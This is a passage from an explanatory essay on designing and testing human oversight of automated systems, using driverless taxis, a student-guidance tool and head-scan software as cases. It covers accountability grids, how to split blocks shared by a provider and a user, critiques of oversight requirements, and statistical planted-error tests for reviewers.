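The second was the path of the evidence from block 9 to block 3. The DMV said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car initially stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. In 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on the company for incomplete crash reports. As with the Hawija footage, a recording existed, but the organisation whose conduct was in question controlled how it reached the forum. A permit could instead require the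 company to send the original recording to the regulator automatically after any collision with a person.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. That was quick for a public authority, but other Cruise cars with the same software kept driving in the meantime. A regulator that receives the recording on the first day could order a temporary stop while it investigates.

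The rules have since changed. NHTSA amended its crash reporting order in 2025. From July 2026, a California law also allows police officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Because police officers are already on the street, this gives block 2 a kind of independent observer that armies don't have. However, officers can only see what a car does in public, not software faults that haven't yet caused a violation.

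### Nine principles beside nine blocks

Calvert, who works on transport at Delft, offers another way of examining such vehicles. He draws nine principles for meaningful human control from work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare:

| Principle | What it requires | Nearest place in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Distinguish people who shape the system from a distance from those close to its operation | Rows |
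| Tracing | Someone understands the system and their own responsibility for it | Blocks 4 and 5 |
| Tracking | The system responds to human reasons | Blocks 7 and 8 |
| Integrated system | Examine every subsystem and how they interact | Links between blocks |
| Design and evaluation | Use the same standard to design a system and to judge it in use | Columns |
| Updating | Designers and regulators change the system, and users and machines learn | Link from after use to before use |
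| Co-creation | Involve a broad range of stakeholders | Block 1 |
| Joint control | Make the roles of person and machine clear | Block 5 |
| Redundancy | Provide a backup in case control fails | Blocks 5 and 8 |

Calvert considers the nine-block model too focused on accountability for weapons to be applied directly to other systems, though he finds its three layers useful. His own scheme adds the physical environment and the other people who encounter the vehicle. Both were important in San Francisco, but the nine-block model has no block for them. His scheme also puts remote supervisors on the boundary between the people close to the machine and those further away. This describes a remote assistant well, since she is responsible for a car that she cannot steer.

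Redundancy is the most useful addition for a designer. Calvert writes that theories of meaningful human control have so far left it out. In the Cruise case, reviewers applying this principle would have asked what happens if the car misjudges a collision and no person can intervene within seconds. One possible answer is a second, simpler check that keeps the car stopped after any impact until a person has looked at the camera images.

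But none of the nine principles provides for a forum. Calvert's scheme includes a regulatory authority and shows feedback going from the road to designers and society, but it does not specify who must supply that feedback or what happens if they withhold part of it. A company could satisfy the principle of updating by correcting its software quickly after a crash and still give the regulator an incomplete account. The grid is therefore still the better tool for accountability. Calvert developed his principles by combining earlier literature, with advice from six experts on which concepts to include, and has not tested them on a working system. The principles are best used as a list of questions for each block.

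### Software that reads brain scans

Gaube and colleagues describe the arrangements around their example, the software that looks for bleeding in head scans, in enough detail to fill the nine blocks:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Approval as a medical device, hospital policy on AI, and contracts | 2. Periodic audits and reports of serious incidents | 3. Regulators can impose sanctions or withdraw certification, and patients can make claims |
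| Socio-technical | 4. Training for radiologists, and protocols for scanning and reporting | 5. The radiologist accepts, ignores or overrides an output | 6. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review patterns |
| Technical | 7. Scan images of sufficient quality, and sometimes patient data | 8. Warnings, highlighted regions and confidence scores | 9. Logs of the software's outputs and the radiologists' responses |

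Every block has an entry, but some of the failures that Gaube and colleagues list occur between blocks. For example, an image may never reach the software's server. If the screen then looks the same as when the software finds nothing, a radiologist could mistake the missing analysis for a clear result. Block 8 therefore needs a third display, "not analysed", alongside "suspicious" and "nothing found".

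Another failure can occur before the radiologist looks at a scan, because the software can also sort the worklist so that suspicious scans come first. If it misses a bleed, the scan may go to the back of the queue, and the patient waits while the radiologist checks the others. She can override any output, but she doesn't know that this one is wrong until she reaches it. Calvert writes that healthcare has not needed its own framework for meaningful human control, since a clear human controller is always in charge of a support system. That is true of the diagnosis, but here the software decides the order in which she reads the scans. A hospital could set a maximum waiting time for every head scan, whatever the software has found.

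#### Who shares a block

Block 6 includes both the provider and the hospital. Gaube and colleagues put senior radiologists, hospital safety teams and the system's designers in one group, which has the authority to restrict or suspend the software and to mandate updates or retraining. In practice, these powers are divided. The hospital can restrict or suspend the software but can't retrain it, while the provider can retrain it but doesn't see how radiologists use it. The hospital's power to mandate an update depends on its contract with the provider. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on vendors as a constraint and diffusion of responsibility as a risk.

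Splitting the block between the hospital and the provider shows the missing link between them. The hospital would collect overrides, later diagnoses and complaints, and decide whether to suspend the system. The provider would analyse errors across all its customers and make repairs. The contract should then specify what each must send the other and how quickly. For example, the provider should have to warn every hospital when one of them finds a serious fault, since the others may have the same fault without knowing it.

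A third organisation may also be involved. Gaube and colleagues mention that hospitals sometimes outsource night-time reporting to a company that uses different AI software. The hospital's log would then cover only the daytime scans, and a reviewer might not realise that some patients are missing.

#### Who can stop the software

| Who | What they can stop | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist | The software's influence on her own reports, by ignoring or overriding outputs or by no longer displaying them | Stop it for her colleagues' patients |
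| Senior radiologists and the clinical lead | Its use for certain conditions or in the whole department | Repair it |
| Provider | The distribution of a faulty version | Decide how radiologists use it |
| Regulators and accreditation bodies | Its use everywhere, by restricting it or withdrawing certification | Protect the patient on the table tonight |

People further from the patient can stop the software for more patients, but their decisions are slower to take effect. The clinical lead's decision is probably the most important, because she can act within hours and protect every patient in the department. The hospital should name in advance who makes that decision at night. A junior radiologist who discovers a fault at 3 a.m. needs either the authority to switch off the software for the whole department or the phone number of someone who has that authority and will answer.

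Reviews of patterns have to be frequent enough to be useful, and Gaube and colleagues suggest holding them weekly or monthly. If a hospital scans 40 heads a day and a scanner update makes the software miss small bleeds, up to 1,200 patients could be scanned before a monthly review, or up to 280 before a weekly one. Gaube and colleagues also suggest reviews after particular events, such as incidents, sudden changes in performance and system updates. Updates are the easiest of these to act on, because the hospital knows the date in advance and can check the first day's scans by hand.

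### Changes for civilian use

The three cases need similar changes, though for different reasons.

When a system's use has no set end, a permission that expires can serve as the end of the mission. The city, regulator or hospital would approve the system for a fixed period, such as a school year, and the approval would lapse unless somebody reviewed the results and renewed it. The expiry provides a date for the final report and a reason to write it. Because stopping is the default, nobody has to prove that a system is harmful before switching it off. A useful system may stop because a committee did not meet in time, so the renewal date should come well before the expiry date.

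Between renewals, the work in the "after" column has to be done as a rolling review, as for any continuous service. Each review needs a date and a named owner, or staff will put it off in favour of daily work.

People affected by a system also need a way to contest what it does. The nine-block model has no obvious place for them, and Verdiesen's exclusion of social accountability is harder to defend outside the military, because schools and hospitals exist to serve students and patients. The clinic's scholars recommended that Helsinki let students correct their data or add context to it, and object when the tool seems to have closed off choices to them. The scholars also asked whether students and parents should be able to opt out of the tool, but left the question open.

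To let people contest results, the grid needs a person in block 6 who can correct a result quickly and an outside body in block 3 that can hear an appeal if that person refuses. The clinic's proposed website, where residents could follow projects and leave comments, is closer to consultation because nobody has to answer the comments. People must also know that a system was involved. A student the tool wrongly flagged may find out when a counsellor calls, but a student it overlooked or a patient whose scan waited in a queue probably never will. Reviewers therefore have to look for these people by checking a sample of unflagged cases.

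Sometimes the affected person is also the overseer. In another of their examples, Gaube and colleagues describe an automated insulin pump whose wearer can override a dose or switch off the automation, while clinicians adjust the therapy and the manufacturer updates the software. The wearer fills block 5 herself and has real authority, but she may be ill or asleep when she needs to intervene, so limits are still needed in block 8.

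Finally, the designer should split every block that a provider and a user share into two, and write the link between the halves into the contract or permit. If a block contains only a right or a principle, the designer should add the office that has to act on it.

| | Helsinki's student tool | Driverless taxis in California | Head-scan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest thing to a mandate | The city's own aims, which left the main problem open | State permits | Device approval and hospital policy |
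| Who can stop it | Not settled in the 2021 proposal, though an Assurance Team could start its removal | The company at once, the DMV by suspending permits | A radiologist for her own reports, the clinical lead for the department, regulators everywhere |
| End date to add | Approval for one school year | Permits that lapse unless the regulator renews them | Approval for each software version |
| Rolling review | Each term, including a sample of unflagged students | After every collision with a person, from the original recording | Weekly, and on the first day after any update to the software or scanner |
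| Place to contest outcomes | A named member of staff who can correct a student's record, then an appeal outside the school | A regulator that hears injured people and other road users as well as the company | A second reading on request, then an outside complaints body |
| Blocks to split | 7 to 9, between the city and its software suppliers | 6 and 9, so that evidence reaches the regulator directly | 6, between the hospital and the provider, with a third part for outsourced reporting |

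## Testing whether a completed scheme works

A scheme is complete on paper once its designer has split the shared blocks, set review dates and named a place to appeal. It records what people intend to do. Someone other than the designer has to check whether they do it and whether it makes any difference, because the designer chose the entries and will tend to believe them.

### How oversight goes missing in a full grid

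Some oversight mechanisms exist only in documents, and the usual sign is that nobody remembers using them. A hospital may never have used its procedure for switching off its scan-reading software, even in a drill. The first doctor who needs to switch the software off may discover that her account lacks the permission.

Other mechanisms operate, but the reviewer depends on the people under review, who may pay the reviewer, choose the cases or edit the report. They may also supply all the evidence, which can undermine even a reviewer with full legal independence. After the Cruise crash, for example, the Californian regulator relied on the company for the video.

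When nobody acts on a finding, it tends to reappear in the next review, or somebody has closed it with a phrase such as "staff reminded". If disciplinary records show that every investigation ends by blaming the operator, the scheme has probably given operators responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control, and warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers.

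### What nobody has validated

Verdiesen acknowledges in her thesis that the nine-block model has not had a structured, rigorous scientific review. For lack of time, she did not validate the framework, the simulated drone procedure or the feedback checklist. She did show the framework to several experts, present it at events for doctoral researchers and publish it in a peer-reviewed journal. Peer reviewers can judge whether an argument is sound, but they cannot determine whether an army that uses the framework makes fewer mistakes.

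She also applied the model to only one case, an aerial weapon in a tactical scenario, and expected that an operational or strategic scenario might reveal other problems. She proposed trying the model on automated vehicles, firefighting and disaster relief with drones.

Other authors have since borrowed or rearranged the grid, but none of those discussed so far measured its effect on oversight. No published trial appears to compare a scheme built on the nine blocks with one built without them. People can fill in the grid for a taxi company or a hospital, which shows that the categories fit but not that the grid improves oversight.

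### The false-assurance criticism

Some critics argue that a requirement for human oversight can do harm even when an organisation complies with it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others stress that officials may depart from a machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk assessments, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing.

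Green also argues that the promise of oversight affects public debate by answering doubts about a tool. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk assessments in sentencing because judges keep their discretion, although the evidence suggests that judges often use it badly. Green adds that oversight policies move accountability from the leaders who choose an algorithm to frontline staff with little power. A carelessly completed nine-block grid could do the same if block 5 names an operator and block 1 names only a policy.

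In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) explains that human oversight appeals to lawmakers because it is easy to add to a procedure and easy to observe. She warns that it can become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting fundamental rights. She writes about courts and public administration, where people expect a human both to exercise discretion and to hear them. An official who silently corrects every wrong benefit decision would meet only the first expectation. A reviewer in such settings should therefore count errors and also check whether people affected by a decision can reach someone who can change it.

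An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) applies the criticism to Article 14 of the AI Act, which it says presumes "almost superhuman capacities". This is a little harsh, since Article 14 requires providers to supply systems that enable overseers to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate". But that wording makes it tempting for a provider to point to a feature, such as a stop button, without showing that anyone can use it in time.

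The reply to the critics is that overseers fail under bad conditions, which designers can change. According to one talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of the Dagstuhl seminar, effective overseers need sufficient power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, and intentions that fit their role. Green himself cites a supporting case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's errors. However, he also cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

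Given this evidence, an organisation cannot assume that an overseer will catch errors, though the evidence does not show that a particular crew, with particular equipment and enough time, will miss them. The organisation therefore has to show that its own oversight works. Manheim and Homewood likewise hold that developers and deployers must argue that their supervision is sufficient for the risk, and that having a human in the loop does not prove that it is.

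### Checklists and trials

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether human oversight works. In a checklist audit, an auditor confirms, for example, that overseers have been trained and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect errors and override them. Checklists are cheap, but auditors using them can certify oversight that does not work. Empirical tests measure effectiveness, but they need specialists, and their results may not apply elsewhere.

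The three researchers suggest running a trial when a checklist gives an unclear result, but a clear result can also mislead, because the checklist may confirm only that the button exists. It is safer to use the checklist to identify the mechanisms the scheme relies on, and then to try them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the Act's requirements with methods of verification, includes both kinds of check. An auditor can confirm from documents that an organisation has defined its oversight mechanisms, but needs to watch operators to assess whether they can supervise the system and intervene.

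Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best one possible. The reviewer should therefore write down what counts as a pass before starting the review.

### Four tests for a reviewer

The time limits in this table are suggestions, which a reviewer should adapt to the speed of the system.

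| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Change a reason | Introduce a new reason without warning, where it would normally reach the organisation. Time each step until the system's behaviour changes, then withdraw the reason. | The behaviour changes within the limit in every trial and changes back afterwards |
| Reconstruct a decision | Pick a past decision at random and give its records to someone who was not involved | Within one working day, and without asking the participants, she can state what the machine received and produced, and what each person knew, did and why |
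| Plant errors | Insert known errors among real outputs and count those that overseers notice and stop | The whole 95 per cent interval lies above the required rate, and false alarms stay below a set limit |
| Follow a finding | Trace a review finding that is at least six months old to the person who had to act, then recreate the situation that produced it | The fault does not recur, or someone with the authority to refuse has given written reasons |

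The first test extends the funeral example to any system whose instructions pass through several people. Suppose a hospital requires its scan software to stop sorting the worklist within two hours of a serious warning from the provider. The reviewer has the provider send a drill warning to the usual address at 10 p.m. on a Saturday. Nobody opens it until 8 a.m. on Monday, 34 hours later. The hospital would probably have passed if the reviewer had telephoned the clinical lead, so the drill has to start where a real warning would arrive. The reviewer should also send a trivial notice, such as a change of invoice address, because a department that switches off its software after every message is not responding to reasons either.

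A few successful tests are weak evidence that the chain works. A chain that failed one time in three would still pass five tests in a row about 13 per cent of the time. The hospital should therefore also time its response to real warnings.

In the second test, the reviewer must choose which decision to reconstruct, since an organisation would naturally offer its best-documented one. A common weakness is a log that records only that the radiologist "accepted" an output, so a reader cannot tell whether she examined the scan first or whether the software recorded acceptance when she closed the window. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, proposes that a record should state what the decision was about, independently of the AI's recommendation. A reader could then see whether the radiologist had to look for a bleed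 or only had to agree with the software. The reviewer should compare the reconstruction with any independent evidence, because a complete record can still be wrong.

The fourth test checks whether a finding has led to a change in practice. In the case of the surveillance drone that filmed courtyards with its camera turned sideways, the army might have responded with a rule that the camera must point down near villages. The reviewer would then submit a flight plan with the camera turned sideways near a village. If the planning software accepts the plan and the officer approves it, the finding has changed only a document. The best findings to test are those that were expensive to fix or embarrassed someone senior, because people are most likely to have shelved them. When another organisation has to make the repair, the reviewer checks whether that organisation has made it.

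These tests rely on the reviewer being independent. A parliament or regulator that doubts the independence of a reviewer, such as an audit committee, can apply the third test to it by planting a faulty case in the records it is about to sample.

### The planted-error test worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital requires its radiologists to catch at least 70 per cent of the software's errors. A reviewer plants 50 errors over 25 days, two among each day's 40 scans, and a second radiologist checks every planted case before a report can reach a patient. The radiologists catch 31 of the 50, or 62 per cent.

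This looks like a failure, but 50 errors are a small sample. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95 per cent confidence interval for 31 out of 50 is about 48 to 74 per cent. This range includes the required 70 per cent, so the result does not show whether the hospital met the requirement.

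| Errors caught out of 50 | Verdict on a required 70 per cent |
|---|---|
| 42 or more | Met |
| 29 to 41 | Undecided |
| 28 or fewer | Missed |

A larger test could settle whether the radiologists meet the requirement. If they caught 93 of 150 planted errors, which is also 62 per cent, the range would be about 54 to 69 per cent and they would have missed it. At two planted errors a day, the test would take 75 days. The reviewer should fix the number of errors in advance, because extending a test whenever the result is inconvenient makes a wrong verdict more likely.

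The total can also hide a serious weakness. Green distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose the reviewer had planned from the start to plant 25 false alarms and 25 missed bleeds, and the radiologists reject 22 of the false alarms but find only 9 of the bleeds. The range for the bleeds is about 20 to 55 per cent, so the radiologists clearly miss the requirement for the more dangerous kind of error, although their total of 31 out of 50 is inconclusive.

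A radiologist who overruled the software every time would catch all 50 errors. The reviewer therefore also counts how often the radiologist being tested rejects correct outputs, where later diagnoses show which outputs were correct. For each error that gets through, the reviewer records whether she failed to notice it, noticed it but did nothing, or tried to act and could not. In the last case, the hospital is at fault, and blaming her would repeat the mistake that the test should expose.

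The calculation treats the 50 judgements as independent, so if one radiologist made most of them, the result applies to her and not the department. Planted errors may keep people more alert than rare real ones do, which would make the result better than their normal performance would be. The test also needs a right answer. Experts can agree on whether a scan shows a bleed, but Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. For a hiring tool, the organisation would first have to choose a definition and justify it.

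### Recording assumptions and failure modes

The nine blocks record which mechanism exists, in which layer and phase. Manheim and Homewood propose a form with seven fields for each mechanism. For the surveillance drone's alert, which would take up two words in block 5, a completed form might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Operator alert near a closed area |
| Time and type | During flight, human control |
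| Risk | The drone films villagers at home |
| Human involvement | One operator watches eight drones and can turn any of them around |
| Feasibility conditions | The radio link works, and the alert arrives 3 km before the boundary |
| Failure modes | Jamming, missed alerts, an outdated boundary |
| Review plan | Planted alerts every three months and after any change in crew or software |

The most useful additions are the feasibility conditions and the failure modes. If an army doubled the number of drones per operator, it would leave block 5 unchanged but would have to rewrite the form. The field for risks also shows which dangers are unaddressed and which mechanisms have no specific purpose in reducing danger.

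The completed forms contribute to the argument that the supervision is sufficient. This argument can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, or a shorter explanation in the document that accompanies an AI model. Manheim and Homewood want the argument to be public or open to outside reviewers, because otherwise nobody can distinguish it from "safety-washing", a show of safety without substance.

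If an organisation has no other measure, they suggest multiplying its rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the hospital's radiologists check 80 per cent of the scans because another company reports the rest at night. If they catch 62 per cent of the errors in the scans they check and correct 90 per cent of those in time, the hospital's own staff would correct 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.90, or about 45 per cent, of all errors in time.

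For a judgement of the whole scheme, Manheim and Homewood adapt one part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model into five levels:

| Level | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves risks undefined or supervision unmeasured, and publishes nothing about it |
| 2 | Publicises its measures, but with a patchy view of the risks and often with false claims that oversight addresses them |
| 3 | Publicly and correctly matches risks with methods, but does not monitor all the important ones |
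| 4 | Publishes risks, trade-offs and suitable measures with the model, but covers only some stages of its life or lacks continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed for similar systems, publishes its measures before even internal use, and watches for new uses and risks |

Any control at level 1 counts as safety-washing, which may cause additional harm through false assurance. This classification lets an auditor judge a scheme bad even if it has nine entries, which the grid alone does not allow.

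The emphasis on publication suits AI companies better than armies. A military unit with excellent but secret procedures would score poorly, so an auditor could instead accept review by a parliamentary committee with access to secret material. The levels mostly describe what a team documents and monitors, and none sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The four tests can supply evidence of how many they do catch. If a team claims that its overseers catch 70 per cent of errors and the test shows otherwise, it is making the kind of false claim typical of level 2, however good its documents are. Manheim and Homewood do not report trying the form or the levels on a working system.

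### Describing the overseers' work

Gaube and colleagues offer a template with more detail about the people. It has an entry for each part of their task and oversight layers and for each step of the overseers' loop. A team fills in the oversight and loop entries separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

The template covers the overseers' competing goals, the thresholds at which they should act, how often they look, how their own software can fail, and the risks that oversight itself creates, such as unclear escalation. The nine blocks have no place for much of this. A designer using the template would have to write down that a radiologist has a target for reports per hour, which may explain a poor result in the planted-error test better than any fault in her training.

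The seminar's participants tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find flaws in a design, but Gaube and colleagues do not report whether anyone then made fewer errors. Neither their template nor the seven-field form has a separate entry for the forum that can demand an account, so a designer still needs the governance row of the grid.

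The seminar report lists measures that could supply the missing evidence, including how well the system performs with and without oversight, how long overseers take to resolve a problem, and how closely they follow protocols. The participants also planned a software toolkit for testing oversight.

A scheme that passes a test once may not keep working. Gaube and colleagues point out that reliance on AI can erode the expertise that people need to oversee it. A department that catches 42 of 50 planted errors this year may catch fewer in three years, even with the same software. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat such tests, but mention system updates and changes of personnel as possible occasions. Skills can fade without either event, so the review plan also needs a fixed date for repeating the test.
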